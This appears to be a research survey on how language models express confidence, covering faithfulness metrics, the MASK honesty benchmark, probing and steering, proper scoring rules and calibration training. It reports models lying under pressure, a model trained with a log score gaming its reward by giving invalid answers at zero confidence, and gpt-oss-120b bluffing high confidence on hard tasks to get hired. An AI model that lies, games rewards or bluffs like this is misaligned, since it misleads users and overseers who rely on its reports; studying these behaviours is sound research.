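*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained two probes on the same layer of a model. One predicted whether the model would accept a particular answer when asked to verify it, and the other predicted how reliably the model could answer the question. The probes used independent directions in the activations, which seems to suggest several beliefs rather than none. The two signals needn't conflict, though, because they concern different events, as response calibration and capability calibration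 do. Someone who knows little about opera can still be certain that a particular answer about opera is right.

Model size also matters. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, while Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related factual questions. But that test concerned beliefs about facts, and a model could consistently name a film's director without having a definite degree of confidence in that answer.

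If a model has no settled belief, its confidence reports are neither sincere nor insincere. They could still be perfectly calibrated.

### Measuring faithfulness

Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, researchers compare its words with an estimate of its internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score the faithfulness of a response like this:

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

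The sum runs over the N claims A in the response. Decisiveness, dec(A), is how certain the wording sounds, which another language model rates from 0 to 1. Internal confidence, conf(A), is the average score of 20 more responses sampled for the same question. Each sample scores 1 if it supports the claim, 0.5 if it doesn't bear on the claim, and 0 if it doesn't support it.

Suppose a model writes that Obama is an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". All 20 samples support the first claim, which sounds fully certain, so the gap is zero. For the birth year, 14 samples support the claim, four don't mention it and two give another year, so internal confidence is (14 + 2)/20 = 0.8. If the rater gives "possibly" a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap is 0.3. The whole response scores 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85.

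A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average by always sounding certain. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues divide responses into ten bins by internal confidence and weight each bin equally, so that always sounding certain scores about 0.5.

They tested 16 models on ten question sets. With ordinary prompts, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers sounded certain even when the samples disagreed widely. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, using the best of several simple prompts for each question set.

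These scores are hard to interpret because a constant reporter can also score well on this metric. If a model gave single-claim answers and hedged every one to a decisiveness of exactly 0.5, its gap would average 0.25 across the bins and it would score 0.75. That is higher than all of those averages, even though the model's wording would give no information about its internal confidence. The correlation between wording and internal confidence is a useful check, and it was close to zero for most of the 16 models.

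Liu and colleagues also compared faithfulness with ordinary calibration and found mostly weak to moderate correlations. All 16 correlations with the Brier score were positive, from 0.04 to 0.66. A higher Brier score is worse, so models tended to be more faithful where their internal confidence predicted correctness less well. This supports treating faithfulness and calibration as separate properties. But the Brier score measured the calibration of the models' internal confidence, not of the confidence they expressed in words, so the comparison doesn't show how faithful a well-calibrated statement is.

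Some methods designed to improve calibration sharply lowered the faithfulness score. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of popular facts, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with a method that has the model list facts and reflect before answering, and to 0.13 with one that estimates uncertainty from the most relevant tokens. Temperature scaling barely changed this score and improved some others. Because the token method estimates uncertainty, its low score may reflect a different estimate of internal confidence more than any change in the model's words.

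### When estimates of internal confidence disagree

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how much the choice of estimate matters. They estimated the internal confidence of models that write out long chains of reasoning, using three methods at each step: token probabilities weighted by hidden activations, token probabilities alone, and whether ten fresh continuations agreed with the step.

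The estimates gave different results for the same text. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities alone, but only 0.10 with the one from fresh continuations. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored as more faithful than QwQ-32B with both estimates based on token probabilities, but as less faithful with the one based on continuations. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal for their words to match.

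Another possibility is that the estimates measure different things. Token probabilities partly reflect wording, so they can be high for a step that is wrong in substance. The scales also differ, so the researchers divided one estimate by eight and capped the result at 1 to fit it between 0 and 1. Dividing by another number would change the gap between confidence and decisiveness, and therefore the faithfulness score, even if the model stayed the same. This affects the correlations less because they use only ranks.

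In one of their comparisons, training Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of reasoning lowered its decisiveness on graduate-level science questions from 0.80 to 0.46, but its internal confidence rose slightly. The result was much the same with either estimate of internal confidence based on token probabilities. The trained model wrote more phrases of hesitation and self-correction. It may have learned the style of a careful reasoner, which is close to the imitation that Lin and colleagues warned about.

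All these studies rate hedging phrases by how they sound to people. But a model might use "perhaps" consistently with a meaning of its own. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by computing a model's average internal confidence when it used a given phrase. They did this for 13 models and 11 question sets.

The phrases had fairly stable meanings within a question set but not between sets. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. Models seemed to rank phrases consistently across question sets, with correlations of up to 0.90, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and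 from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, a hedge is some sign of doubt, but the choice of hedge gives little information.

Sampling agreement can also be a poor estimate of belief when a model has been told what to say. Suppose a company instructs a model to say that the company's product is safe, and the model says so confidently in all 20 samples. Sampling agreement would put the model's internal confidence at 1 and make its statement look perfectly faithful, even if the model would have said the opposite without the instruction. Detecting this requires asking the model again under different conditions.

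### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, does exactly that. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request to write a press statement for someone who would benefit. This yields its statement, S.
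2. The model answers the same question under neutral conditions, three times over. For yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief, B.
3. A language model translates all the answers into positions on the proposition, and a program compares them with each other and with the truth, T.

A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief. If the poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 3% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate, while one that knows the true rate but writes 3% is accurate but dishonest. A model that gives inconsistent answers to neutral prompts is classed as having "no belief" about the proposition, so it cannot lie about it.

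The results come from models available in early 2025. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

The fall in honesty may be partly an artifact of the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief count as honest. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to lie. The results still rule out the idea that models become honest simply by becoming more knowledgeable.

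Ren and colleagues checked whether the test detects something like lying by telling GPT-4o to drop its role and asking whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 84% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The automated grading agreed with human grading 86% of the time, so a noticeable share of its verdicts are probably wrong.

MASK tests a model's assertions rather than its stated confidence, but the same design would work for confidence reports. One could ask for a percentage under neutral conditions and again when the model has something to gain from sounding sure. This test would share a weakness with MASK, which treats another of the model's statements as its belief. A model whose private confidence is 90% on some questions and 30% on others, but which always reports 60%, with or without pressure, would pass.

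### Looking for belief in the activations

A model's activations might reveal a belief that the model never states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such a belief in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, using its activations just before it began to answer. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances. Both worked fairly well on new questions. The first explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

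Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain information about when it is likely to be wrong, but that the model does not use this information when stating its confidence.

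Perpendicular directions alone wouldn't establish that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. If one neuron tracked accuracy and another tracked stated confidence, their directions would be perpendicular, but the two neurons could still rise and fall together on every question. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. In the reverse test, the stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. There was some overlap, with correlations of up to 0.40 between the best-matching combinations of directions, but most of the information seemed to be separate.

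The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar found one direction by comparing average activations for high and low stated confidence, and another by comparing them for high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, they were negatively aligned, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to the reasoning process. But they say they took all activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts on the problem, so the request to solve it may change the activations, rather than the reasoning itself.

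They then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence through steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations. For each question, they added just enough of a stated-confidence direction to make the model's report match the probe's estimate. This reduced ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can give different numbers to questions that had the same stated confidence, so it can add resolution. But the corrected report is more sincere only if the probe's estimate was the model's belief.

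### Evidence that models act on confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found much less hidden information about correctness. They gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions and trained a probe on its activations just before it answered. The probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from Gemma's rescaled token probabilities.

Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe separated right and wrong answers by 1.88 standard deviations, which would be an AUROC of roughly 0.9 if both groups followed bell curves. Much of the difference from the Gemma probe may be due to the tasks. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted a success rate over 50 attempts, which largely measures how hard the question is. The Gemma probe had to predict the result of a single choice among four options on difficult factual questions.

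The more important result in the Gemma study is that confidence affected whether the model answered. The researchers gave it the option of not answering and steered its activations toward higher or lower confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions at the low end, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% at the high end. A mentalist would want this kind of evidence because it shows an internal state causing a choice.

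The steering result is a little hard to interpret because the researchers built the steering direction by comparing cases where the model leaned strongly toward answering over declining with cases where it leaned only weakly. The direction must therefore partly encode the choice between answering and declining, so some effect on that choice was to be expected. In their analysis, about two thirds of the effect came from shifts in the probabilities of the options, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model turned those probabilities into a decision.

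They also found that stated confidence carried information that token probabilities did not. In all four models they analyzed, each signal helped predict when the model would decline, even after controlling for the other, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Gemma's activations predicted both signals, so the researchers describe the signals as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. If they are right, a model can have a belief that neither its words nor its token probabilities fully express.

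In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where stated confidence comes from. They showed Gemma a question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate the answer. A language model processes text in order, so any confidence found in its activations at the line break right after the answer must have formed before the model reached the request.

They found such a signal in three experiments. Steering at the line break changed the confidence Gemma stated, while steering one token later had no effect. When they replaced the answer's activations with uninformative averages, stated confidence fell to the lowest category, and restoring the original activations at the line break partly reversed the drop. They also copied activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. This lowered the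 confidence Gemma stated on the second question, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. So Gemma wasn't just reporting how probable its answer's tokens were, and it wasn't computing its confidence only as it wrote the number. That counts against the view that stated confidence is mere imitation, although an imitated number could also be computed early and stored.

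The timing of the question may explain why one study found stated confidence nearly separate from accuracy while another found that it reflects an evaluation of the answer. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their chances before answering, when they had no answer to evaluate. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked afterwards, and Gemma's reports then had a respectable AUROC of 0.71. They found a similar mechanism in Qwen2.5-7B, so model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

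### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe that predicts correctness shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model believes anything about it. The probe may use features that the model does not associate with correctness, such as a problem's length or subject.

Ghosh and colleagues tested for this by comparing their probes, each at the earliest layer where it worked, with a simple classifier given only which words occurred in each question. The probe failed to beat the word classifier in 12 of 24 cases, including nine of the 11 involving factual questions. The probes did better on grade-school arithmetic. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, for example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.71 and the word classifier was at chance. These probes predicted whether repeated answers would agree, so the result doesn't carry over directly to probes for correctness,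 but it shows why probes need to be compared with a classifier based only on the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* includes a similar check, in which surface features of the text added nothing to the prediction.

A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used probes to read both correctness and stated confidence from positions in the text where steering had no effect on Gemma's output. They warn against drawing conclusions from probes without causal tests such as steering.

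Steering is better evidence, but it has limits too. Steering along Miao and Ungar's stated-confidence direction raised Mistral's average reported confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%, so the direction controls the model's stated confidence. But a model whose reports didn't match its beliefs would presumably have such a direction as well.

A better candidate for belief would be a state that forms before anyone asks for a report and also guides other choices. One could use this to detect the model that always reports 60% but believes 90% for some questions and 30% for others. One could offer it the choice between answering and passing from the study by Ghosh and colleagues, where answering is the better choice only above a confidence of two thirds. A model that believed its 60% reports would always pass. If the model answers the fifty questions it rates at 90% and passes on the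 rest, it is using information that its reports leave out.

However, choices reflect what an agent wants as well as what it believes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to pass whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. When its rescaled confidence was 80%, it already passed half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Anyone who inferred its confidence from that choice alone would conclude that it was about 46% sure. It may have been less confident than its token probabilities suggested, or it may have been unusually reluctant to make mistakes. A model could also learn to make its choices fit its false reports. (An impossibility result on eliciting what a model knows but doesn't say, covered in a later section, bears on this case.)

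## Which scoring methods reward a truthful report

A model that assigns a probability of 90% to some of its answers and 30% to others may report 60% for all of them if nothing rewards a truthful report. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability one actually assigns gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but ECE and most other calibration measures are not proper.

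### Why the Brier score rewards the truth

Suppose a reporter believes that an answer has probability p of being right and reports r. The squared error will be (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so the reporter expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on the report, and the first part is zero only if r = p. Someone who believes the probability is 60% therefore expects a score of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%.

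Similar-looking scores can fail to reward a truthful report. If the penalty were the distance between the report r and the outcome (1 or 0), someone who believes the probability is p would expect a penalty of p + r(1 − 2p). For any p above one half, this falls as r rises, so the best report is always 100%. Someone who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

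Proper scoring rules reward a model for reporting its actual belief, even when that belief is inaccurate. Judged by its own belief, an overconfident model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting that overconfident belief. The incentive against small misreports is also weak, since a report five percentage points away from the belief worsens the expected score by only 0.0025.

### Why calibration error rewards a constant report

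*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which ECE penalizes truthful reports. Each question in a test has its own true probability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster knows them all. No two of these probabilities are the same, so if the forecaster reports them, each report forms a group of one case with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Every report is at least 1/3 away from its observed frequency, so the ECE is at least 1/3 no matter how many questions there are, and about 0.48 on average.

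A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions and always says 50% does far better than the truthful one. All the forecasts fall into one group, so the ECE is the chance difference between 50% and the share of events that happened, which is about 0.04 with 100 questions and 0.004 with 10,000. Even a forecaster who always says 51%, and so is slightly miscalibrated, easily beats the truthful one.

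Binning makes the problem much smaller. With ten bins of equal width, the truthful forecaster's ECE would be about 0.08 with 100 questions and 0.008 with 10,000. Both are still twice the constant forecaster's, but the difference hardly matters on a large test.

Hartline and colleagues proved that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the calibration error, for any set of outcomes. The theorem covers ECE with and without bins, as well as several newer measures. It holds for ECE because overestimates and underestimates cancel when all the cases are in one group. Putting all the answers of the invented four-level system into one bin lowered its ECE from 0.07 to 0.04 for the same reason.

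In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) raised the question of whether calibration measures reward truthful forecasts. They studied forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. In their main example, events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Heads will rarely come up in exactly half of the tosses, so the 50% forecasts will usually be slightly miscalibrated.

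A strategic forecaster can fix this by lying. After heads, the forecaster says 50% for the event that never happens, and after tails, 50% for the event that always happens. Every block then contains two 50% forecasts, and exactly one comes true, so the calibration error is zero. (Foster and Vohra's theorem, that a forecaster without any knowledge can stay calibrated, also relies on offsetting past errors.) The lie doubles the Brier score, from 0.083 to 0.167.

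To discourage false forecasts meant to cancel other errors, Haghtalab and colleagues compute the calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts and average the results. A random subset often includes a false forecast without the error it was meant to cancel. They proved that truthful forecasts then score within a constant factor of the best possible score.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) showed that, in this sequential setting, a measure cannot be even approximately truthful if its error both bounds the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts and is low for someone who says 50% for fair coins. This conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise.

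### A calibration measure that rewards the truth

In an ordinary test of a language model, all the reports are in before anyone reveals the outcomes. Hartline and colleagues found a measure for this setting, the averaged two-bin calibration error, that is exactly truthful as long as the outcomes are independent. It works like this:

1. Pick a threshold between 0 and 1 at random, and put the reports below it in one bin and the rest in another.
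2. In each bin, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of answers.
4. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

To see why this rewards the truth, suppose the reports are the true probabilities. The total difference in a bin is then zero on average, and its expected square is the variance of the number of right answers in the bin. Variances of independent outcomes add up, so this equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the answers in the bin. Adding the two bins gives the same sum over all the answers, wherever the threshold falls. The reporter therefore gains nothing by moving answers from one bin to the other. In general,

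expected error = error measured against the true probabilities + Σ p(1 − p) / T²

The first part is zero for truthful reports and can't be negative.

The usual binned ECE with squared gaps does not reward truthful reports, because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of answers in the bin, so a reporter can gain by putting more answers into the same bin. If every bin holds the same number of answers, the division affects all bins equally and the squared version is truthful. Evaluators who already use equal-sized bins would only have to square the gaps and break ties between equal reports at random.

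Hartline and colleagues illustrate their measure with two questions whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. The table adds ECE and the Brier score, and all figures are expected values:

| Score | Always 50% | Truthful (25% and 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Averaged two-bin error | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.188 |

The constant report scores better under ECE, the truthful report scores better under the Brier score, and the two tie under the averaged two-bin error. The tie is reasonable for a calibration measure, because reporting 50% for both questions is calibrated.

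Truthful reports score strictly better than any others if the forecaster must choose a method before the questions are drawn at random. A calibrated forecaster's expected two-bin error is then the expected Brier score divided by the number of questions, T. For example, a constant reporter who always says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and a sorting reporter who says 90% or 30% has one of 0.15. Their expected two-bin errors are 0.0024 and 0.0015 on 100 random questions, and both are nearly zero on 10,000.

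Even a truthful calibration measure doesn't measure resolution, because it should approach zero for every calibrated reporter, including one who knows only the base rate. An evaluator who wants to reward information about individual answers needs a score like the Brier score, which stays at 0.24 for the constant reporter however long the test is.

### Training with the Brier score

Developers can also use a proper score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out many responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives the reward

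R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest at c = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, finding better answers also increases the expected reward.

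The first term of the reward is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers to which it assigns zero probability of being correct and truthfully reporting 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen with some proper scores, even if right answers earn a bonus. They trained models on a toy task in which one possible answer was always invalid. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.02.

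*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier penalty being at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. But the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a right answer matters too. If the reward were z − 2(c − z)², an honest model's expected reward would be 2p² − p, which is negative for any p below one half. Whenever the model was less than 50% sure, it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

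### When training rarely tries the right number

A proper reward makes the true probability the best report, but the model still has to try that report during training. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported this problem with RLCR, the reward used in the earlier result where Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Throughout that training, the model used only a few confidence values per question.

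Their explanation is that a model hardly learns about values it rarely uses. They treat the choice of a confidence value as a choice from a fixed list, where training adjusts a preference for each value. The size of the adjustment for a value is

(probability of using the value) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports 95% confidence in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. Reporting 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.63 for reporting 95%. But the model reports 30% so rarely that the adjustment toward it is only 0.004. If the model reported the two values equally often, the adjustment would be 0.106, about 25 times as large.

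Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra round of training before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, so a model that can't tell its right and wrong answers apart should still learn to say 60%. (A model that could tell them apart perfectly would learn to be too cautious, since it should say 100% and 0%.)

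The researchers then select the same number of responses for each target value, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0% or 100%. They train the model to reproduce the confidence targets of all these responses, but the reasoning and answers of only the correct ones.

The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics questions, which resemble the training questions, and eight sets of general questions, which don't:

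| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Using CalibSFT before RLCR improved every measure, and accuracy rose by just under two percentage points on both groups of questions. It also improved average ECE and AUROC when used before each of four other reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration. On general questions, however, the benefit for RLCR was mostly in calibration, as ECE fell by 0.13 and AUROC rose by only 0.02. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on these questions.

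These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that RLCR doesn't improve discrimination. On the mathematics tests, the model trained with RLCR alone had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than the original model's. Training on correctness alone raised it by only 0.01, so the calibration reward probably did help. The flat AUROC was measured during a training run, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why the final tests differ. The safer conclusion is that concentrated confidence limits what RLCR can achieve, since spreading confidence out before RLCR led to better results.

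The RLCR reward compares stated confidence with correctness, not with internal confidence, so better scores don't show that the reports became more faithful.

### When the reporter has something else to gain

Strict propriety guarantees a truthful report only if the score is all the reporter cares about. Suppose a reporter who believes the probability is p reports r and receives the Brier penalty, but also earns a bonus of 0.2 × r because higher confidence impresses users. The best report is then p + 0.1. Even a tiny bonus leads to some exaggeration, because a small exaggeration barely increases the expected penalty.

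If every report is ten points too high, users can subtract ten. A bonus for passing a threshold does more harm. Suppose the reporter gets a bonus of 0.04 for any report of at least 60%. For someone who believes 50%, saying 60% lowers the expected score by only 0.01 before the bonus, so lying gives a higher total. The same is true for every belief between 40% and 60%. All these cases get the same report, so recalibration can't separate them. Lovén and Tarkoma analyze incentives of this kind in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), where an AI system faces a penalty for inaccurate reports and an approval rule that depends on what it reports.

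Users of many commercial AI systems can't impose such a penalty and can only stop using the system. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) models this situation as a game between a user and an AI agent. In each round, the user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which always works and takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy (an 85% chance that it succeeds) or hard (15%), and then reports high or low confidence. Delegating is worthwhile for the user if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

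The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, so only its reputation can restrain it. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or less able (20% are). She updates her beliefs after each round, but sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated the task.

Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports whatever gets it hired. In the first round, if the user expects every agent to be honest, she will blame bad luck when an agent reports high confidence and fails, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent will therefore bluff on a hard task, since failing won't damage its reputation.

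A better reputation can lead an agent to bluff more. If its reputation is good enough that the user would still trust it after a failure, the agent always reports high confidence. If one failure would destroy her trust, an agent that cares mostly about the current fee still bluffs every time, while a more patient one bluffs only sometimes. Agents may also understate their confidence, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest.

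The results on how much agents bluff concern equilibria in which both sides' behavior depends on the past only through the agent's reputation. Honest reporting fails even without this restriction, but the proof for the first round assumes that the two sides never play a last-round equilibrium when another would be better for both.

### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's place for the first round. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), so it didn't have to estimate anything. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight of the current round, and collected 3,999 valid reports. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones.

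The prompt instructed the model to maximize its earnings and described it as a strategic agent whose reports needn't be true. The 56% rate therefore doesn't show how often the model would mislead users without such instructions. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always bluff. The payoffs it stated when asked suggest that it was too pessimistic. When the user was certain to hire it after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. Its choices were nearly always consistent with its own estimates.

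The bluffing hurt the score mostly by lowering resolution. An able agent that reported like this model would succeed on 76% of the tasks to which it gave the high report of 85%. The calibration term would be only 0.008, but resolution would be 0.025, compared with 0.078 for an honest agent, because most of the hard tasks would get the same report as the easy ones.

The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered each question twice, once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence, and once as the agent in the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers from 478 questions.

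| Measure | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. Shortening the game prompt or removing the instruction to reason about the user didn't restore accuracy. The smaller difference in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of strategic reporting than the rise in overconfidence. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%, which leaves little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

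This part of the study used one model and one set of questions. No user responded to the reports, and the researchers didn't play a second round.

### What the misreporting would cost a user

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose if strategic agents reported the way gpt-oss-120b did. The calculation for a single round is short enough to do by hand. The table shows the user's average payoff with each type of agent:

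| Situation | Able agent | Less able agent |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest agent | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Strategic agent, user believes its reports | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Strategic agent, user knows how it reports and how able it is | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A trusting user ends up worse off with the less able agent than with no agent at all. A user who understands the agent's behavior can avoid this by ignoring the agent, since a high report means only a 36% chance of success. This understanding doesn't help with the able agent. A high report still means a 76% chance of success, so hiring the agent is the right decision, but the user can't tell which high reports are bluffs.

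The full calculation covers two rounds and averages over all the beliefs in the experiment. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from honest agents. Of this loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which even a fully informed user can't recover. The other 29% comes from her trust in the reports. If every agent were strategic, she would be better off without agents unless at least 64% of them were able.

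These percentages depend on several assumptions. The user is modeled by a formula, which assumes that she updates her beliefs perfectly and never hires an agent just to learn about it. The 68% figure assumes that she starts with correct beliefs about how many agents are honest and able. The second-round behavior of strategic agents, who always report high confidence, comes from the theory and not from the experiment. The most manipulative version of the prompt would raise the loss to 85%.

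A suitable penalty could make honesty the agent's best strategy in this game. Suppose the agent must pay back 0.417 times its squared error on every task it is hired for, and can report any percentage. If its true chance of success is exactly 60%, the expected penalty for reporting 60% is 0.417 × 0.24 = 0.10, the same as its fee. Below 60%, it would lose money by claiming enough confidence to be hired, and above 60% it does best by telling the truth. But this works only for a single round, and only if whoever sets the penalty knows exactly what the agent gains from being hired. If the agent also gained 0.05 in some other way, such as from data it collects on the job, it would again profit from exaggerating when its chance of success was somewhat below 60%.

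## When a confidence report helps someone decide

Even a truthful confidence report is worth nothing to a user who would do the same thing without it. A report's value to a user is how much it improves their decisions, which depends on the report itself, the stakes, and what the user already knows.

### Accepting or checking an answer

Take the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 of them right, and suppose a user can either accept each answer or check it. Checking always catches and fixes a mistake, but counts as a loss of 1. Accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 4. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average loss from accepting it is 4(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is above 75%. The user therefore has the lowest average loss by accepting answers that are more than 75% likely to be right and checking the rest.

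If a user knows only that 60% of the 100 answers are right, they should check them all. That costs 100, while accepting them all would cost 160 (40 wrong answers at 4 each). The constant reporter, which gives 60% every time, adds no information, so the cost stays at 100.

The sorting reporter assigns 90% confidence to fifty answers and 30% to the other fifty. The user accepts the first fifty, of which five are wrong, and checks the rest. The errors add 20 and the checks add 50, for a total of 70. Checking all hundred answers would total 100, so the reports are worth 30. The overconfident sorter assigns 100% and 40% to the same groups. The user makes the same decisions, because 100% is also above the 75% threshold and 40% is also below it. Its reports are therefore worth 30 too, even though it is worse calibrated than the constant reporter.

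A user who knew which answers were wrong would check only those 40, at a cost of 40. No report could therefore save more than 60, and the two sorters save 30.

### How the stakes change the value

If accepting a wrong answer costs L, the user's threshold is 1 − 1/L. The table shows the total cost for a user who knows the base rate and takes every report at face value:

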